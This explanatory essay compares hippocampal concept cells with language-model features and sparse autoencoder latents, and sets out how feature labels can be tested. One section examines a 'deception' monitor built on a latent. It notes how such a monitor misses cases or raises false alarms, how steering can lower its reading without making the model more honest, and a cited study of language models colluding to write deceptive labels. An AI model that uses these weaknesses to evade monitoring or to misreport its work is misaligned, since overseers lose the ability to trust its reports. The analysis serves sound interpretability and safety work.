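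Neurons that respond to combinations may be more common than the table suggests. Bausch and colleagues chose the pictures because neurons responded to them, but they did not screen combinations this way. Each session tested only 20 of all the combinations a patient might remember, so a neuron for one particular dinner with a friend would almost certainly go unnoticed. Even so, they found 50 such neurons, far more than the three or so expected by chance.

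During and after the task, picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before question neurons in the hippocampus. They showed no such tendency before the task. The task may have strengthened connections between the two groups. If so, the brain can store an association by linking two groups of neurons, without using the same neurons for both items. The evidence is thin. It comes from 40 pairs of neurons in six sessions, and only three of those sessions, from two patients, showed the effect individually.

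Arruda and Quian Quiroga take the story experiment as evidence against the index neurons that Kolibius and colleagues reported. They object that the earlier study did not test two episodes involving the same person, so a neuron that seemed to represent an episode may have responded to one concept twice. But the medial temporal lobe may be more flexible in other tasks. Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) report in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* that neurons' representations change between a spatial task and a memory task.

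### What earlier words change

In a transformer, context enters through attention. At each layer, an attention step adds information from other words to a word's vector. For a model that reads from left to right, a simplified version is

$$x_t'=x_t+\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts}\,Vx_s$$

where $x_t$ is the vector at position $t$, $a_{ts}$ is how much that position draws on position $s$, and $V$ is a learned matrix. The vector for "Jackie Chan" in the Christmas story can therefore contain information about Christmas and waterfalls, and a decoder with access to the whole vector could probably tell the two stories apart. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* tested the added information separately from the full vectors. It predicted people's brain activity during natural language about as well as the full vectors did.

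A vector can change without every feature in it changing. If the directions for Jackie Chan and Christmas are at right angles, adding Christmas to the vector leaves the reading for Jackie Chan the same. This resembles Bausch and colleagues' result, with directions in place of groups of neurons. Comparing one concept cell with a model's whole vector exaggerates the difference between the brain and the model.

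Recordings during speech show effects of context. The Baylor laboratory's hippocampal recordings matched BERT's context-sensitive word vectors better than Word2Vec's fixed ones. According to an abstract that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, words further apart in Word2Vec had more similar firing patterns. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* also reports a better match with context-sensitive vectors outside the hippocampus, in a frontal language area of three people who listened to a podcast.

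These results may not conflict with the story experiment, because a word's meaning can depend on context even if a neuron's response to a concept doesn't. "Bank" means different things in different sentences, but Jackie Chan is the same person at the waterfall and elsewhere. A neuron that responds to riversides should therefore respond to "bank" only when the word means a riverside.

Dijksterhuis and colleagues showed that concept cells can respond to pronouns, whose meaning depends almost entirely on context. In *Concept cells and pronouns*, Dolan (2024) reports that 22 patients first looked at pictures of familiar people while the researchers searched for concept cells. The patients then read sentences such as "Shrek and Fiona went to a restaurant" and "He ordered a drink", and answered a question about who had acted. The analysis included 307 hippocampal units. A cell that responded to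 Shrek's name fired again at "he" when the pronoun referred to him. ScienceAlert reports that "she" did not reactivate the cell, and neither did "he" if Shrek was missing from the first sentence.

The patients also made more mistakes about whom the pronoun meant when the response was weaker. Some sentences introduced two men, so "he" could refer to either. In those, the patients were more likely to choose Shrek when the cell had responded more strongly to his name earlier in the trial. The sentences were simple, though, and in the unambiguous ones gender was enough to identify the person.

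A concept cell for Shrek became active again when the pronoun "he" referred to him. This is one of the closest parallels with a transformer, where attention can bring information about Shrek to the position of "he", so a feature for Shrek could be active at a word that doesn't name him. However, the cell's activity had faded before the pronoun appeared, whereas a transformer keeps the vectors for Shrek's name available as long as the text fits in its context window.

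### Two languages, one arrangement

Two systems may arrange concepts in the same way while their individual units respond to different things. A study of bilingual patients in *Cell* illustrates this within one brain. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes four people who had learned English and Spanish by about age five. They listened to stories and podcasts, read phrases aloud and held conversations in both languages while the researchers recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons.

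A few percent of the neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra". Most had different preferences in the two languages. But the distances between words' firing patterns were similar in both languages, so if "cat" was close to "dog", "gato" was also close to "perro". Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* adds that this was still true when the researchers excluded the neurons that responded similarly to translations.

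Yan explains the result as a rotation. The same neurons take part in both languages, but the directions that carry the meanings are different. With two neurons, the firing rates might be:

| Concept | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (5, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Dog | (5, 2) | (4, 5) |
| Galaxy | (1, 1) | (5, 1) |

In both languages, cat is 1 away from dog and 4 away from galaxy. The first neuron looks like an animal neuron in English, but in Spanish it fires as much to "galaxia" as to "gato". The second neuron looks like an animal neuron only in Spanish. Real recordings are noisier, and a neuron's estimated preferences would also differ somewhat between two sets of English words, so some of the mismatch between languages may come from estimation error.

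*Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* compares the patients' neurons with multilingual BERT (mBERT), a language model trained on many languages. It reports that mBERT also has a shared arrangement of meanings, with different directions for each language. Distances in the model resembled those in the hippocampus, but Yan notes that the model's distances depended more on similar spelling, as in "universe" and "universo". Ait Hou and Hwa found that spelling similarly influences neurons in language models.

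Rotating a set of points leaves the distances between them unchanged, so a match between distances can't show that individual units are alike. For example, if three concepts each have their own neuron, a rotation can make every neuron respond to all three concepts without changing the distances between them. The match also doesn't show that models have few neurons that work across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) found neurons in multilingual models that represent a concept in more than one language. When they manipulated neurons they had identified from Spanish text, the model produced coherent English.

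Similar distances between concepts don't single out the hippocampus as a language model's counterpart, because any system that learns what words mean will probably place cats nearer to dogs than to galaxies. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of people who heard the same story in English, Chinese or French. A model fitted to one language group's brain activity predicted the other groups' activity, both in language areas and in other parts of the cortex. Language models trained on different languages also developed similar arrangements of concepts.

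Concept cells alone would produce a map in which associated concepts are hardly closer together than unrelated ones. In Gastaldi and colleagues' example, each assembly has 460 neurons, and two assemblies share 18 if their concepts are associated and about one if they aren't. If members fire at a rate of 1 and other neurons at 0, the distance between two concepts is the square root of the number of neurons that belong to exactly one of the two assemblies. That is $\sqrt{884}\approx29.7$ for associated concepts and $\sqrt{918}\approx30.3$ for unrelated ones, a difference of 2%. If the hippocampus has a map with clear neighbourhoods, most of its structure probably comes from neurons with broader responses, and the overlap that the associative account depends on would barely affect it.

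### Which units can we compare?

A hippocampal neuron is a physical cell that fires when its input passes a threshold. Researchers can describe activity in terms of any combination of neurons, but each neuron still fires or stays silent separately. Some of the numbers inside a transformer are not separate units in this sense.

The main vector at each word position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own output. For a layer of neurons, this is

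$$x'=x+W_{\text{out}}\,g(W_{\text{in}}x)$$

where $g$ is a function such as the ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. Now rotate the stream with a matrix $R$, and adjust the weights to match by replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$. The layer then computes

$$Rx+RW_{\text{out}}\,g(W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}Rx)=Rx'$$

because $R^{\top}R$ cancels out. If we adjust every other part that reads from or writes to the stream in the same way, the model makes the same predictions. Only the coordinates of the residual stream have changed.

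In the earlier plane, a rotation can move Aniston from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower from (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). Neither coordinate then looks polysemantic, but the model behaves as before, so the polysemanticity came from the choice of axes. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a typical coordinate of a random direction is about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. Nearly every coordinate will therefore respond slightly to nearly every concept, whether or not those concepts are associated.

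The neurons inside the layer are different, because rotating their inputs changes what the ReLU does. If two neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, their outputs are 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by a quarter turn first makes them 1 and 1, which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating the result back gives 1 and −1 rather than 1 and 0. Elhage and colleagues say a layer like this has a privileged basis, meaning its computation makes some axes special.

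The distinction is less strict in practice. The most common training methods adjust each weight separately, so they can favour some axes of the residual stream, and trained models often have a few coordinates with unusually large values. Even so, a unit inside a layer is a better counterpart to a hippocampal neuron than a coordinate of the stream. The neurons that Dreyer and colleagues studied in ResNet50 are units inside layers. Haider and colleagues' "neurons" are coordinates of the stream, so an overlap between two concepts there is weaker evidence about how the model organises them.

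A neuron with a threshold can still represent more than one thing. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports that while people played a chase game, single hippocampal neurons responded to a mixture of the player's position, the prey's position, the predator's position and where the player was looking. A cell that receives input from many such neurons takes a weighted sum of their signals, much as a neuron in a language model reads a direction. A direction across many hippocampal neurons can therefore affect other cells even when no single neuron's activity tracks it.

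For the residual stream, a sparse autoencoder latent is a better unit than a coordinate. If we rotate the stream and the dictionary together, every latent still fires for the same texts, and the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty don't change. But a latent depends on the dictionary's size, sparsity penalty and random seed, whereas a hippocampal neuron exists before anyone records it. If a neuron responds to both Aniston and Kudrow, researchers still have to explain why, but they don't have to ask whether a different dictionary would have split it in two.

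## What does a human name for a feature entitle us to infer?

A researcher usually names a feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or has a language model do the same. From the name "Jennifer Aniston", a reader can easily infer three separate claims. These are that the feature fires whenever a text concerns Aniston, that it fires for nothing else, and that the model uses it to represent Aniston, for example when answering who played Rachel in *Friends*.

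These claims can come apart. The hippocampal neuron named after Aniston fired to her photographs but also to Kudrow's. A feature could even fire for Aniston and nothing else while the rest of the model ignored it. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What to test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It fires for Aniston | New texts about her, including unusual ones | Texts about her that leave it silent |
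| It fires for nothing else | A sample of everything that activates it, however weakly | Active texts that don't concern her |
| The model uses it as Aniston | Changes to the feature while the model runs | Answers about her stay the same, or unrelated answers change |

Nobody can fully establish that a feature fires for nothing but the concept it is named for. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018) make this point about concept cells in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, since no experimenter can test every concept. Sampling can only limit how often the feature might fire for something else. If a researcher reads 300 randomly chosen passages that activate the feature and all of them concern Aniston, the researcher can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its activations concern something else. That limit applies only to the kind of text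 in the sample.

### Scoring "Aniston" and "Friends"

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) treats a label as a classifier that predicts whether a feature will fire. We can then score the label in two ways:

$$\text{precision}=P(\text{active}\mid\text{label fits}),\qquad \text{coverage}=P(\text{label fits}\mid\text{active})$$

Low precision means the feature often doesn't fire on inputs that fit its label. Low coverage, which most papers call low recall, means the feature also fires on inputs that don't fit the label.

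Take an invented collection of 100,000 passages, sorted by main subject:

| Main subject | Passages | Passages that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Aniston | 600 | 600 |
| Lisa Kudrow | 250 | 250 |
| The series *Friends* | 150 | 150 |
| The other four lead actors | 1,000 | 0 |
| Anything else | 98,000 | 0 |

The label "Aniston" is too narrow. Its precision is 100%, because the feature fires on all 600 passages about her, but it covers only 60% of the 1,000 active passages. The other 400 concern Kudrow or the series. The label "Friends", meaning the series and its cast, covers all 1,000 active passages but is too broad. Its precision is 50%, because it also fits the 1,000 passages about the other actors, where the feature does not fire.

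A common way to check a label is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall. If the raters saw a fair sample of the active passages, they would give "Friends" a perfect score, because the sample would leave out passages about David Schwimmer, which don't activate the unit. If they saw only the strongest activations, and these were all about Aniston, "Aniston" would get a perfect score too.

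Adding random passages that don't activate the feature hardly helps. Only about 1% of these silent passages concern the other actors, so the label "Friends" is correct for 99% of them. Averaging its accuracy on active and silent passages gives 0.995, compared with 0.80 for "Aniston". If the silent passages all concerned the other actors, "Friends" would score 0.50, no better than chance, and "Aniston" would still score 0.80. The research group EleutherAI recognised this problem and proposed taking the silent examples from latents with similar directions. Intersection over union counts both kinds of error by dividing the number of passages that both activate the feature and fit the label by the number that do either. It gives 0.60 for "Aniston" and 0.50 for "Friends", but these scores don't show that "Aniston" is too narrow and "Friends" too broad.

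### Some phrase always fits

The label "Aniston, Kudrow and their series, but not their co-stars" scores 100% on both measures. The redescription problem is that once someone has seen what a unit responds to, they can always find a phrase that covers it, if only by listing the items. The label "academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text" is just as accurate for the polysemantic unit that Bricken and colleagues described, but nobody would call that list a concept.

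A unifying phrase is a more tempting label than a list. The invented feature might represent "blonde sitcom actresses and their shows" or "the careers of Aniston and Kudrow". Both phrases fit the counts about as well as the list does, provided the collection has no passages that distinguish them. They differ in what they imply about new texts. If the first is right, the feature should fire for Kaley Cuoco, the blonde star of *The Big Bang Theory*. If the second is right, it should fire for *The Morning Show*, a later drama series with Aniston, even if the text doesn't name her. The list implies neither prediction. The researcher has to write down the label and its predictions before running the new texts, because otherwise they can stretch the label to fit any result.

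Good labels are also easy to find for features that training did not discover. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that kept parts of the dictionary random. The latents scored 0.87 for interpretability in the random versions and 0.90 in the trained ones. Bolukbasi and others had earlier found that random directions also pick out coherent patterns. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder found a feature the model uses, although the trained latents' labels may still be correct.

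Conversely, one phrase can fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone described 101 latents. On average, a reader who knew a latent's label would still have about seven latents to choose from.

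Some of this is harmless, because the "plural nouns" latents came from different layers and a model may well represent plurals in several places. But the experts' notes show that some of these latents responded mainly in algebra or scientific writing, which the label leaves out. McCann proposes testing each label on pairs of texts, one that activates the latent and one that activates only a close neighbour. If "plural nouns" fits both texts, it doesn't help tell them apart and scores about 0.5.

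### How well do automatic labels pass?

Sparse autoencoders have too many latents for people to label, so language models write most of the labels and usually score them too. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 subjected the labels or the latents to harder tests.

The simplest test of a name is to try new items. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, without any label, and had it write ten similar ones. They then counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents in Gemma 2 2B whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor writing doesn't explain the failures, because human raters found 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with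 83% of the passages that did activate it.

About 94% of the well-labelled latents fired on more than half of the new passages. That is encouraging, but Tian and colleagues had to leave out nearly four fifths of the latents they sampled because they were too rare or stopped firing when a passage was shortened. The remaining latents were probably simpler than average. Wider dictionaries also did worse on average, as we would expect from absorption.

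Near misses are a harder test of a label than random counterexamples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe a latent that fired for words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". The label "words beginning with 'sta'" fits these examples but is too broad, because the latent did not fire for "state", which had its own latent. Random counterexamples would rarely reveal this kind of gap. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that sentences close to a latent's real examples are better at exposing this.

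The most striking failures concern an abstract label, "reasoning". In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for latents much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text, and took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the words or phrases most strongly associated with a latent into ordinary text significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of these latents.

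They then tested 248 of the remaining latents on texts written by a language model. Some texts only sounded like reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opened in the same conversational style. Others contained real reasoning in different words. None of the latents passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed.

This test is very strict because the language model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and a latent for Aniston might also fail it. Running the same test on latents with uncontroversial names would show how much of the result is specific to reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues also note that a model could spread its representation of reasoning over many latents.

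They give a reason to expect this from a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a text's activation contains a cue, the word "wait", with a strength of 1 along one direction. The reasoning itself has the same total size but is spread over 100 directions at right angles, with a strength of 0.1 along each. For each direction, the autoencoder chooses the strength $z$ that minimises

$$(h-z)^2+\lambda z,\qquad z\geq0$$

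where $h$ is the true strength. The best choice is $h-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 and all 100 parts of the reasoning drop to zero. The latent that remains fires reliably on reasoning texts, so someone is likely to label it "reasoning", but it detects the word "wait".

### Weak activations and unreliable scores

A label should also hold across the full range of activation. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Paulo and Belrose tested this without labels. They looked at five passages, four of which activated a latent about equally strongly, and tried to pick out the fifth. They were right 65% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% when the four passages were among the strongest activations. Weak activations were therefore harder to interpret, as Kopf and colleagues found for neurons,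 but they still carried some meaning.

Checking the whole range by hand takes a lot of work. In the invented collection, only one passage in 100 activates the feature, so a rater would have to read about 100 random passages to find one that does. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost of rating for vision models about thirtyfold by showing raters the most informative inputs more often and correcting for this in the final estimate.

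Automatic scores can also be high for the wrong reasons. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads a label and a passage with some words marked, and judges whether the label describes the marked words. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in stored tests of GPT-2 latents, the passages that should fail averaged 3.6 marked words and those that should pass averaged 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given how many the failing passages had, was 97% accurate, compared with 84% for the language models that read the labels.

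Chen found no sign that the language models were using this shortcut, and did not show that published rankings of latents are wrong. Replacing the real labels with shuffled ones is a better check. On passages without such cues, predictions from the real labels correlated with the latents' activations at 0.33, while predictions from shuffled labels correlated at 0.01. The labels therefore contain information about the latents, but are far from a complete description of them.

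Human judgement is less favourable than the scores. In Kim and colleagues' study, three experts examined latents from Gemma-2-9B, along with labels from three language models. They judged 45% to 51% of the latents to be well explained, and most of the others seemed to have no coherent pattern. A rule based on scores alone accepted 58% of these noisy latents as well explained. The experts' percentages are rough, because each expert gave a final verdict on only about 100 of the 16,384 latents and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. On a reference set, the classifier was much less accurate than the experts.

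### Does the model use the feature?

All of these tests concern what activates a feature, so they can't show what the model does with it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates three possibilities for a feature named "sentiment". Its activity may predict whether a text is positive, changing it may make the model write more positively, or the model's judgement of sentiment may depend on it. Only the last would justify saying the model uses the feature as sentiment.

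Testing a feature by changing it and watching the output can suggest an effect the feature doesn't normally have, or miss one it does. Suppose an Aniston latent never rises above 2 and affects later layers only above 5. Raising it to 10 may make the model write about Aniston, although the latent never does so in ordinary use. Or suppose two latents both carry the information and the model can use either. Removing one changes nothing, even though the model relies on the pair. A better test removes the latent when it is active at its normal strength, both alone and together with its closest neighbours, and compares the effect on questions about Aniston with the effect on questions about other actresses.

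*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a way to score a feature's label by the effects of changing that feature. It found that this approach could explain some features that the other methods missed, so for those features a name based on effects may be more useful than one based on what activates them. Such tests are still uncommon, and Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, calls current practice "largely correlational and ad hoc". Khera proposes removing each latent on a series of inputs until there is enough evidence that the model depends on it, using a statistical method that limits false discoveries across the whole dictionary.

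### Do directions match human ratings?

Another approach starts with a human concept and looks for a matching direction. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, did this for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. They used a survey in which people in the United States had rated words on these scales, and kept 301 words. The model's direction for each scale came from ten pairs of opposites:

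$$d=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_j^+-a_j^-}{\|a_j^+-a_j^-\|}$$

Here $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the model's embeddings for a pair such as "kind" and "cruel". A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its embedding and $d$.

In models from the Gemma 3 family, the scores correlated with people's ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. The correlations between scales matched better, agreeing at 0.82 between the survey and the model across all pairs. For example, people who rate a word as soft also tend to rate it as kind, and the model's scores follow the same pattern. Three underlying dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the model's scores. The main one was clearly good against bad, as in the survey.

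This is good evidence that the directions are related to the human scales, but weaker evidence for their individual names. Suppose a direction tracks only how good a word is and correlates with ratings of goodness at 0.7. If ratings of goodness and kindness correlate at 0.8, the direction will correlate with kindness at about 0.56, even though it contains nothing specific to kindness. To justify the name "kind", researchers would have to compare words that have the same goodness rating but different kindness ratings.

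The overlap between directions also affects steering, in which someone changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a direction. If directions $d_A$ and $d_B$ have length 1 and an angle $\theta$ between them, moving a word's vector $w$ a distance $c$ along $d_A$ changes its reading along $d_B$ by

$$(w+c\,d_A)\cdot d_B-w\cdot d_B=c\cos\theta$$

With a cosine of 0.3 and a move of 0.35, the reading changes by about 0.1. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether such shifts affect what the model writes. For example, when they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel", it became more likely to answer "kind". Across pairs of scales, the side effect grew in proportion to the cosine. For the most closely aligned scales it reached about 10 percentage points in the smallest model, and it was smaller but still clear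 in the larger ones.

The overlap can be removed before steering, but when Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that does this, the match with human ratings fell by about 20%. People partly mean "good" when they say "kind", so a direction for "kind" that excludes "good" matches the word less well. This resembles the associative account, in which the overlap carries information. Someone who steers a model towards kindness should therefore expect it to change on related scales too, and should measure those changes. The experiment moved single words in the model's input embeddings, so side effects in deeper layers could follow a different pattern.

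### A monitor for "deception"

Suppose a company monitors its model by raising an alarm whenever a latent named "deception" fires. People may have chosen that name because the latent fires on passages about deception, such as a summary of a novel about a con man. A latent can respond to this topic without detecting whether the model is deceiving anyone, just as the supposed reasoning latents responded to phrases that often accompany reasoning.

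The three claims in the label then matter in practice. If the latent doesn't fire for every kind of deception, the monitor misses some. Tian and colleagues raise the same concern about a latent named "harmful requests", which may respond to only some of them. If the deception latent also fires for other things, the monitor raises false alarms, which matter most when deception is rare. Suppose the model deceives the user in 100 of a million conversations, and the latent fires in 90% of those and 1% of the others. The monitor then raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

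The company should therefore test the monitor on honest texts about lying and on deceptive answers that contain no words about lying. The tests should include examples from the model's own work, such as a false report that a program passed its tests. Absorption might keep the general latent from activating in such a case. The company should also be careful about who writes the labels. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels that still looked interpretable.

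Whether the model uses the latent matters most if the company steers against the latent to suppress deception. Subtracting the latent's direction will lower the monitor's reading whether or not the model becomes more honest, so a lower reading isn't evidence that the steering worked. The company would need to check the model's statements against facts it can verify. Steering could also weaken related abilities, such as writing fiction or recognising a scam, if their directions overlap with the one for deception.

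### Concepts without human names

Kozlowski and colleagues' results suggest that models organise many concepts much as people do, as does Zada and colleagues' earlier finding that models trained on different languages develop similar arrangements of concepts. Human names for features therefore have a reasonable chance of being roughly right.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the opposite assumption, that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some machine concepts therefore have no human name, and even those that seem shared differ in detail. Their example of a misleading name is OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", whose activity matched the sentiment of film reviews fairly well. They would call its concept sentiment$_M$ (M for machine), as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has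 worked out.

Their best evidence for concepts without names comes from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol after a move that surprised expert players, and people still don't fully understand the general idea behind it. Schut and others later extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. However, language models are trained to predict what people write, which encourages them to represent the distinctions people make, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without that pressure toward human concepts.

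Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that the gap will close as models improve. They expect it to widen once models do things that people can't. They also point out that a meaningless change to a prompt can drastically change a model's response, which no human concept seems to explain.

The two sides conflict less than they seem to. Kozlowski and colleagues built their directions from pairs of English words, so their method could only find concepts that people already have words for. Their results show that models contain many such concepts, but not how many others they contain. Conversely, the discovery of a few concepts that are new to grandmasters doesn't imply that a typical feature in a language model is unfamiliar to people.

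We can also have a concept without a single word for it. English has no word for "Aniston, Kudrow and their series, but not their co-stars", but the phrase is easy to understand. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may be possible for any concept, but argue that we need short words to reason with it and combine it with others. They therefore propose inventing new words, and in their experiments they added some to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the embeddings of those words. One of the new words let users control the length of the model's answers. Paulo and Belrose doubt that an interpretable latent needs a description at all, as long as people can tell from examples which new texts will activate it.

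A new word for a feature avoids the assumptions that come with "deception" or "sentiment", but coining one teaches us nothing about the feature. People would learn the word's meaning from examples, as they do with other words, and could still generalise wrongly. We would therefore have to test it in the same ways as the old word, by checking it against new texts and near misses and by changing the feature to see what happens.
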